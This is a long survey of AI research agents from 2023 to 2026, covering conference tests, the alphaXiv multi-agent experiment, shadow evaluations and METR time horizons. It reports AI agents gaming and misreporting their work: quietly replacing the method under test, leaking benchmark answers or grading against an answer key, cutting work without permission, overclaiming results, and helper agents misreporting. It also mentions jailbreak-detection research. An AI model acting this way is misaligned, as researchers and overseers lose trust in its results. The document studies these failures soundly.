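Two start-ups reported acceptances in 2025, soon after Sakana AI. Autoscience said that its system, Carl, had written papers that passed review at an ICLR workshop. It said people approved the move from one step to the next and helped with citations and formatting. Intology said that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language-processing research that is much more selective than a workshop. People made the figures, formatted the citations and made minor fixes. In both cases, the company itself judged how small the human contribution was.

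*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that reached a main conference with more human help. Its developers used it to extend a method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual algorithm. They verified the output thoroughly, edited the manuscript and submitted this one paper to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, which accepted it as a talk. *The Agentic Scientist* credits the paper to the human researchers, who used the system as a tool and remain responsible for the paper's claims. Zochi's developers might have described some of the same help as finishing touches. Nobody has settled where help ends and authorship begins, so "fully AI-generated" has no fixed meaning across these reports.

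Agent Laboratory produces a report rather than a finished paper, so that a scientist can see what the system has done, scale up the experiment and write the paper. In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), AI reviewers gave these reports an average of 6.1 out of 10 and human reviewers gave them 3.8, which is a reason to distrust automatic marking of complete papers.

Some systems produce more papers than people can read. FARS, built by the start-up Analemma, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours in early 2026. People set the broad research directions and let it run. A published batch of 100 is better evidence than a single accepted paper, because readers can see the weak papers too. But an expert who spent four hours on each paper would need ten working weeks to review them all.

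A few pipelines work outside machine learning. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes one that uses more than 50 agents to run studies with human participants. It took about 17 hours per study, excluding data collection, and its agents wrote an average of 7,696 lines of analysis code. As with laboratory robots, the system shortened the thinking and writing, but not the time participants needed to take part.

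### Agents4Science

Researchers at Stanford University held an online conference, Agents4Science, in October 2025 to study such work in the open. The conference required AI authorship (*Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, 2025), which most journals and conferences forbid. People could contribute, but AI had to do most of the work, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*.

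*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed the complete papers, and a human expert also read 79 of them. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete papers. They published the total number of submissions, so this rate is easier to interpret than a company's announcement. It still partly reflects the AI reviewers' judgments, because no human expert read the other 174 complete papers.

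Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* reports that most of the papers were computational. One of the three prizes went to a study of low-income residents and towing fees in San Francisco, and another to a study of whether an AI agent can fool AI reviewers with bad papers. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney rejected the exercise, arguing that science is "a collective human enterprise". James Zou, one of the organisers, said that scientists have an incentive to hide their use of AI, and that the conference wanted to collect real data on it.

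### Four projects at Lossfunk

One of the 48 accepted papers came from Lossfunk, a small AI laboratory, where Trehan and Chopra had tried to turn four ideas into papers using a pipeline of six agents. Unlike most developers, they also published what went wrong with the other three ideas.

The agents combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, turned the ideas into hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, chose revisions and outlined the paper. Claude Code wrote the software and the full text. The process started with more than 135 papers and narrowed the ideas to four. The team asked the original papers' authors for their opinions before committing to any idea. One idea, about AI players that cooperate with strangers, failed while Claude Code was carrying it out. Two others, about models that learn to simulate an environment, failed when the team evaluated the results.

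The fourth tested whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, can be detected by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The method did not work well, because models with stronger safety training can give such consistent answers that the signal disappears. The conference accepted the paper as a useful negative result. Three of its four reviewers, including the human one, rated it a borderline accept.

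Trehan and Chopra sort the problems they met into six kinds.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Told to find the newest version of a software package, the agent skipped the search and installed an old, familiar one |
| Implementation drift | When training proved slow, the agent replaced the method under test with a simpler standard one |
| Loss of memory and context | The agent made up its own settings instead of using those in the plan |
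| Overexcitement | Drafts described the work as "the first ever" in its field, whatever the results |
| Too little knowledge of the field | The agent went on testing a hypothesis although the baseline performed 95% below its established level |
| Weak scientific taste | An experiment ran with a single seed, too few to separate an effect from chance |

Implementation drift is the most dangerous of these for a reader, because it produces no error message. Trehan and Chopra reduced it by making the agent write and test code before running it. They did not measure how often each failure occurred, and four projects are too few to estimate rates. The models date from 2025. Current ones may do better, though Lee and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in 2026.

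The project also shows how hard it is to state the human share of the work. On the conference's checklist, the team rated design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI, and the hypothesis as 50–95% AI. Yet people chose which ideas to pursue, ended most of the failing experiments, and edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims. In the successful project, some of the output was degenerate, and this went unnoticed until a person intervened. Both accounts can be true if the percentages measure the amount of code and text, because a decision to stop an experiment adds almost nothing to either.

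### How errors compound

Suppose a pipeline has six stages and does each one correctly 90% of the time. If errors at different stages are independent and nobody catches them, the chance that a paper is sound is 0.9^6, or 53%. At 95% per stage it is 74%, and at 99% it is 94%. For 90% of papers to be sound, the pipeline would need to do each stage correctly more than 98% of the time.

A 90% score on one stage is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the finished paper. The 47% of papers that fail still have an abstract, figures and references, like the good ones. *Survey of AI for Research v0* summarizes this as "local quality is not global manuscript validity". One good paper doesn't show that a pipeline is reliable either, because a pipeline that succeeds 53% of the time will often produce one.

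The calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent and go uncorrected. If some topics are too hard for the system, its errors will cluster on those topics. In the extreme case, a system might fail at every stage on one topic in ten and succeed at every stage on the others, making both the individual stages and the whole process 90% reliable. A check that finds and repairs half of the mistakes after each stage would raise the overall success rate from 53% to 74%. Under the original assumptions, Lossfunk's one success in four would correspond to about 79% reliability per stage, though such a small sample fits a wide range of values.

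Checks on finished papers catch some of their flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which an automated review passed only ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted manuscripts.

### 936 agents and 35 laboratories

The largest test so far ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss preprints. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues report in *A Society of AI Scientists* that 936 agents wrote 936 studies, with code and data, and shared them on a common preprint server. The experiment began with one human laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35 (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In most experiments, the agents trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion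 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which are small by current standards.

People chose the models, broad topics and budgets, and supplied the hardware. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. People were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much they had intervened, so nobody has fully verified those reports.

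To measure quality, the team compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 preprints written by humans on matching subjects in the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them out of ten. The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports the average scores.

| Criterion | Agents | Human preprints |
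|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents led on rigour, but Maier reports that their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and that papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges also saw only the text, so they scored how rigorous each paper looked. The team itself found text-only judging unreliable when it tested 21 set-ups in which a model judges papers by reading them. All of them failed a simple sanity check that used text with its words scrambled.

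A closer comparison showed a much larger novelty gap than the 0.4-point difference. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. The team compared 125 of their studies on it with 166 human papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a concept or a problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier adds that 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built.

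These percentages probably overstate the difference, because the human papers had already passed reviewers who reward novelty and the agents' studies had not. A fairer comparison would also include the rejected human papers on the subject. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 20% and 89%.

### What happened when the code ran

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and other agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. A guest editor wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms and ran them on the papers' deposited data. The referees had labelled 156 of these criticisms as major, and in 77 of those cases the result overturned the paper's main conclusion.

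The 77 are major criticisms that proved fatal to a paper's headline conclusion when someone tested them. The figure does not mean that half of all the agents' papers were wrong, because referees had already suspected a serious fault in each case and two criticisms may concern the same paper. The same test on the 120 minor criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 24 cases, so a referee's label was some guide to how much a problem mattered, but not a reliable one. The text alone did not show which half of the major criticisms were justified.

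Other results from the journal support this reading. Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the limitation was disclosed in the text. While the referees were paused because credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

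The agents reported failure more readily than published human papers usually do. Only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the agents often misinterpreted failures. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated it as proof that there was no effect, which a small study can't establish. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

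In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores led them to converge on an early leader instead of exploring. Without human direction, they mostly worked on small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks.

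## Choosing problems and abandoning dead ends

The agents on alphaXiv ran their experiments with little help, but few of their studies introduced anything new. They lacked research judgment, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, decide what evidence would settle them and recognise dead ends. A biologist uses this judgment throughout the yeast study, in at least five kinds of decision, rather than in a separate stage.

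| Decision | In the yeast study |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Ask why X slows growth, or whether it also harms yeasts that infect people |
| Deciding what evidence would settle it | Require the dye to enter cells before growth slows, at more than one dose |
| Dividing time and money | Spend a week on cheap tests of five explanations before spending two months on one |
| Recognising failure | Accept, after three sound experiments, that the membrane is intact |
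| Starting again | Go back to the iron explanation instead of writing a paper on why leaks are hard to detect |

These decisions are hard to test because the biologist sees only the result of the option they chose. If the membrane idea fails after two months, nobody knows what two months of work on iron would have produced.

### Two unpublished papers

The most detailed test is a shadow evaluation published by Kirgis and colleagues in August 2026, in which agents worked on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits, such as formality or caution, and control each one by changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The second concerned models like TabPFN, which predict a missing column of a table, such as a diagnosis, from examples of completed rows. The agent had to design an alarm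 that goes off when new data make the predictions worse but not when the data change harmlessly, without access to the right answers.

The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising routes, and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had a computer with web access, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for renting processors, and it could check its spending and the clock at any time. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a helper agent that saw only the finished paper. The agents had five days, but both handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated a weak reject, so the team gave them a sixth day.

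The original authors then graded the papers on the NeurIPS scales.

| | Personas | TabPFN alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence, of 5 | 4 | 5 |

The agents' problems lay outside the engineering. They used hundreds of hours of processor time without serious trouble. When four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a later experiment seemed to reverse its main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

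Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

### Five hours of exploration out of 42

The failures began when those first ideas ran into trouble. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods, but a quick test of the first gave some positive results, so it ignored the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. Agents in the pilot runs had also explored too little, so the team had tried to prevent this by barring agents from writing the paper for 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough.

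The TabPFN agent gave up on ideas too quickly. It tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and then argued that signals from inside the model could not provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. If one approach in ten works, six attempts will all fail 53% of the time (0.9^6). If each test also misses a working approach half the time, all six will fail 74% of the time (0.95^6). The agent's tests were small and used artificial changes to the data, so its six failures were weak evidence for its conclusion.

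Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas after small tests left them with the least interesting ones. They worked on those for days, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither changed its basic approach, even though either could have started a helper agent with no memory of the failed work.

### Rejected drafts and unspent money

The agents had plenty of warning. The helper agent never recommended accepting a draft, and the TabPFN paper went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a weak reject each time. The AI reviews also caught many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as the hand-picked personality traits. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which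 had recommended accepting early drafts.

The Personas agent used just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One of them declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. A person with a rejected draft and money and time left would probably run a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge time because they learn from human writing. An agent can edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to take that speed into account when it plans.

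The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The team had bought a review for each agent, but only one agent used it.

### The rerun and the study's limits

The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its $3,000 too quickly, in just over two days and mostly on testing hypotheses. By the time it began to scale up one solution, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a real dataset with shifted data, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

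Apart from the small sample, the main weakness is that the graders were not independent. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they were co-authors of the evaluation. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, had also co-written the original TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their main protection against bias is that they released the reviews, and the logs for the Personas question, so that others can check.

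Some features of the test may have made the agents look worse than they are. A bug in OpenClaw reset the TabPFN agent's session 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, and the agents lost some of their working memory with each reset. The agents also had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. But the bug can't explain the results of the rerun, which used a different scaffold.

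Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief. A scaffold that forces an agent to start over might fix the second problem but not the first.

### Newer models

In its essay about the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), the team says it will regularly run shadow evaluations with newer models. Until those results appear, the closest substitute is the test by Lee and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That test gave the models the research direction and the conditions for success, so it covered only the later parts of judgment.

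Those parts were still weak. In 34 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues read closely, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but noted the shortfall or carried on instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it reduced the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse on the full dataset and on all three new materials. It noted both results and wrote the paper anyway. The agents had no time limit, and the team restarted each one up to five times if its work was incomplete, so lack of time was not the reason. For any given agent, longer runs did not produce better papers.

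Newer Claude models did better, however. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluation, met 60% of the scientists' detailed requirements for a follow-up paper, while Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%. GPT-6 Astra met 84%, but it was also the judge.

### Noticing evidence without acting on it

To abandon a dead end, an agent has to change its mind when the evidence goes against it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes several ways agents fail to do this. One agent, asked to identify a molecule from its spectrum, proposed a structure that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and kept the structure as its answer. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the overall figures from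 that work, which covers more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests the same weakness by editing the data behind benchmark questions. When the edited data supported a different answer, agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the edits removed the evidence, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit, sometimes after reporting that the data did not support any answer. A scientist who relies on such an agent may get an answer based on the model's prior assumptions rather than the data.

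Better scaffolds might help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent built around planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a protocol made the agent record each belief and the evidence that changed it, the agent completed the whole cycle, including the updates. This makes the reasoning easier to check but doesn't show that the conclusions were better. Bisht and colleagues' study of 25,000 runs is less encouraging, since the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%.

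### Choosing the question

In the tests described so far, the agents were given a question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own and wrote five papers. Two AI models reviewed each paper twice. They rated the questions 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5 on average, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. An experiment with a predictable result teaches little, even when done well. AI models are poor judges of novelty, so the ratings are only a rough guide.

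*ASI-Bench* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck for AI agents is turning a method into a complete procedure, not selecting the method. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 60 tasks with decreasing amounts of guidance. When the agents were no longer told which method to use, the average score fell only from 29.1 to 26.6. The low scores leave room for doubt, though, because an agent that can't carry out the right method gains little from being told which one it is.

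Using AI may also change which questions people choose. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.6%. Bisht and colleagues think that AI draws researchers towards problems with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. In battery research, for example, a model can search for materials that conduct ions well, but someone first has to decide whether conductivity matters more than stability, cost or recycling.

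### Anthropic's next-step test

The best evidence that judgment is improving comes from Anthropic's test of a smaller decision, choosing the next step in a research session. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

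The sample favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. A model can beat a poor choice without having good judgment. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a share w of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model wins overall at a rate of:

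0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If a fifth of the decisions are detours, the model beats the researchers 29% of the time. It would match them only if 68% of their decisions were detours. These are rough estimates, because real sessions also contain middling decisions, which neither sample covers.

Another weakness of the judging is that nobody carried out the model's suggestion, whereas the judge knew how the researcher's step had turned out. An untested plan can look better than it is, as the Stanford reviewers found with AI research ideas.

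The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so the choice of moments can't explain the later model's higher score. Chance might explain part of the gain, which is only about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent. The judge may also prefer the way newer Claude models write. Anthropic gives a single approximate figure for both models on the strong moments, so it is unclear whether the models are also catching up with people's good decisions.

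Anthropic argues that the daily work of research is largely a chain of such next steps. If so, a model that keeps improving at them should eventually be able to run an investigation. The shadow evaluation is a reason to doubt this, because its agents took many sensible small steps, such as rerunning a doubtful experiment, on projects they should have abandoned. But those agents ran on Opus 4.8, and a model that is better at small steps may also be better at noticing that the whole project has failed.

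### Can training supply judgment?

Anthropic argues that models may eventually acquire "research taste", just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny. It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. So even if models never acquire taste, a researcher who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which people chose the problem and agents did nearly all the rest, is consistent with this argument. Anthropic sells these models, but it also says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce the judgment to choose problems.

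Bisht and colleagues think the obstacle lies in how developers build the models. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratories, so they give a model few examples of when to give up. Training on human preferences then pushes its answers towards what the raters already believe. To look for this effect, the team asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses extending 102 published papers. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten models to only 3.6. Asking several AI systems is therefore a poor substitute for asking several people with different views, though the experiment did not measure how much human experts reading the same paper would agree.

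They do not claim that an autonomous AI scientist is impossible. They propose training models on records of failed experiments, using simulations to check a model's reasoning, and giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs that they must update. A 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues supports training on failures. Their model, trained on unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals, predicted successful conditions better than experienced chemists did.

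The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different fields. Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where a test can take months and its result still needs interpreting, while Anthropic's evidence comes from research on AI. An AI company can log every failed run, so it already has much of the failure data that a chemistry laboratory lacks.

The third position is that good science needs people whatever the models can do. *Nature* took this position in an editorial published with the Co-Scientist and Robin papers in May 2026. Nature Asia lists the editorial under the title "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". *AI and authorship* makes the argument more fully. It accepts AI's help with nearly every part of research, but argues that people must pose the questions, make the choices and interpret the results themselves, rather than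 just approve a process that machines direct, because a paper is a record of human judgment and an AI can't take responsibility for it.

This is partly a claim about quality, and Bisht and colleagues support that part by citing Bianchi and colleagues, who found that people and AI together produced the best work and that quality fell under full automation. The rest is about responsibility and values. Whether battery researchers should put recycling ahead of conductivity depends partly on what people want, so even perfect predictions of experiments from a model would not settle it. Some developers build their systems around this division. In the research system from Queen and colleagues, scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue and agents do the rest, though in another mode the system chooses them itself.

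### What would settle the dispute

Repeated shadow evaluations would be the most direct test. If newer models, trained in much the same way as today's, start to earn acceptances on new, unpublished questions, that would support Anthropic's view. If their engineering improves but they still drop good ideas and polish weak ones, Bisht and colleagues are probably right that the training has to change. The graders should not know which papers came from an AI, so the agents' papers would have to be mixed with human papers on the same questions.

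Anthropic could also repeat its next-step test on decisions drawn at random and carry out both the researcher's choice and the model's. It would take about 200 decisions to distinguish a model that wins 60% of the time from one that wins half the time. Carrying out both choices would take a lot of work for long projects but would be feasible for debugging sessions, many of which take only hours.

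A third experiment would test Bisht and colleagues' explanation itself. Developers could train two copies of one model, one with a large collection of failed experiments and one without, and measure how soon each abandons an approach that cannot work. The test should also include sound approaches that are slow to show results, because otherwise a model that had merely learned to give up early would score well.

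Researchers could test *Nature*'s claim about quality by giving the same questions to agents alone, people alone and mixed teams. The claim would fail if agents alone matched the mixed teams over several years and in several fields. *Nature*'s claim about responsibility would remain, because no experiment can decide who should answer for a result.

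## How fast each stage changed from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, people handed part of the work in every stage of research to AI, but some stages changed much faster than others. The table gives one result for each stage and year, along with the work people still did. Each result appears under the year developers or testers first reported it, except the 2023 entry for writing, which comes from a later audit of papers published that year.

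| Stage | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Coscientist searched the web and equipment manuals. People set the task. | PaperQA2 matched biologists on questions about single facts. People had to check its citations. | otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies when screening. People checked the reviews it updated. | AI screening kept 81% of eligible epidemiology papers. People fetched the paywalled ones. |
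| Hypothesis | FunSearch proposed programs that solved mathematical problems. People posed the problems and wrote the scoring. | Reviewers rated AI ideas more novel than experts' ideas. People did the judging. | Co-Scientist's top idea matched an unpublished finding about bacteria. People chose the question. | Agents on alphaXiv chose their own hypotheses, but only 20% of their studies of continual learning introduced something new. People chose the broad topics. |
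| Design | ChemCrow planned how to make four known products. People set the goals. | The AI Scientist planned variations on a program. People supplied the program. | Robin chose a cell test and a follow-up experiment. People changed the test material. | GPT-5 designed 480 plates, two of them badly flawed. People set the limits and improved the ingredients. |
| Execution | Coscientist ran two known kinds of reaction. People moved the plates. | Agents reproduced about 20% of CORE-Bench studies. People had to rerun the rest. | Agents saturated CORE-Bench. People corrected some of the grading. | Nine agents beat two researchers at weak-to-strong supervision. People chose the problem, data and metric. |
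| Analysis | A-Lab's software identified materials from X-ray patterns. People later redid the analysis by hand. | Models struggled with multi-step analysis. People had to connect the steps. | 85.5% of Kosmos's data-analysis statements were accurate. People had to find the wrong ones. | The best agent reproduced 48% of results on BixBench3. People wrote the analysis plans. |
| Writing | One biomedical paper in 2,828 contained invented references. Authors were supposed to check them. | The AI Scientist drafted whole papers for about $15 each. People judged whether they were valid. | One of three AI-written papers passed workshop review. People picked the three. | 936 agents wrote 936 studies. People chose the topics and budgets. |
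| Checking | GPT-4 could not reliably tell sound chemistry from flawed. Chemists had to judge. | PaperQA2 looked for contradictions in 93 biology papers. Experts accepted 70% of those they checked. | AI commented on about 20,000 ICLR reviews. People wrote the reviews. | AI reviewed 22,977 AAAI papers in under a day. People still reviewed every paper. |

The 2024 entry for analysis comes from Kong and colleagues, who cite two tests from that year, DiscoveryBench and ScienceAgentBench. Their account of the wider field also fits the table. Before 2024, most systems helped with a single task. The first pipelines linking several stages appeared in 2024, and by early 2026 developers had built specialised systems for nearly every stage.

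People's role also changed. In 2023 they still carried plates for a system that could plan a reaction. By 2026 they mostly chose the problem, supplied the materials and checked the output. Execution on a computer changed most. Checking changed least, since people in 2026 still did the full job of checking alongside the machine.

The table can't show how fast each stage changed, because nearly every cell comes from a different test. CORE-Bench is the only test that appears in two columns. Measuring speed requires scoring an old model and a new one on the same scale.

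### Time horizons

The best-known scale of this kind is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in human working time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it.

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
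2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write such a curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.5, then for a 45-minute task t/h is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon may still fail one 45-minute task in five.

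Real models can have curves about this shallow. METR's February 2026 time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, which Wikiwand reproduces, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a calculation error in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% figure as about 12 hours.

### From four minutes to twelve hours

Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, had a time horizon of four minutes. In about two years the horizon grew 180-fold, to twelve hours, which is about one doubling every 3.2 months.

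The published trend is slower. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. The difference comes mainly from the starting point. GPT-4, released a year before Claude 3 Opus, also had a horizon of four minutes, so starting with Claude 3 Opus leaves out a year in which the horizon hardly changed. Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 spreads the same 7.5 doublings over nearly three years, which gives a doubling time of about 4.7 months. A line fitted through many models depends much less on the choice of first and last model.

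The end point is also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The doubling time over those two years would be 3.8 months with the lower figure and 2.4 months with the upper one. The interval is wide because the model succeeded at nearly everything in the test, so few tasks were hard enough to show its limit. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

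ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better established than any single horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend too.

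Some doublings are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, the 180-fold rise should not be described as 180 times more ability. The first 2.9 doublings, from 4 to 30 minutes, took relatively little improvement, and the other 4.6, from 30 minutes to 12 hours, took more.

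### What the horizon leaves out

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and each has clear instructions and an automatic check, so the horizon does not mean that an agent can do half of everything a researcher does in 12 hours. METR compares the tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. A researcher who has spent a year on a codebase might finish the same task much sooner.

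METR's time horizon covers only two of the seven stages, execution and some analysis. It doesn't cover choosing a hypothesis or deciding whether a result is right. Agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

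In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI models. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests, but METR's staff do the first kind of experimental design for a living, so they were well placed to grade it.

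### Inside OpenAI

AI companies can also look at how their own researchers use AI. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher, still working under supervision, by March 2028.

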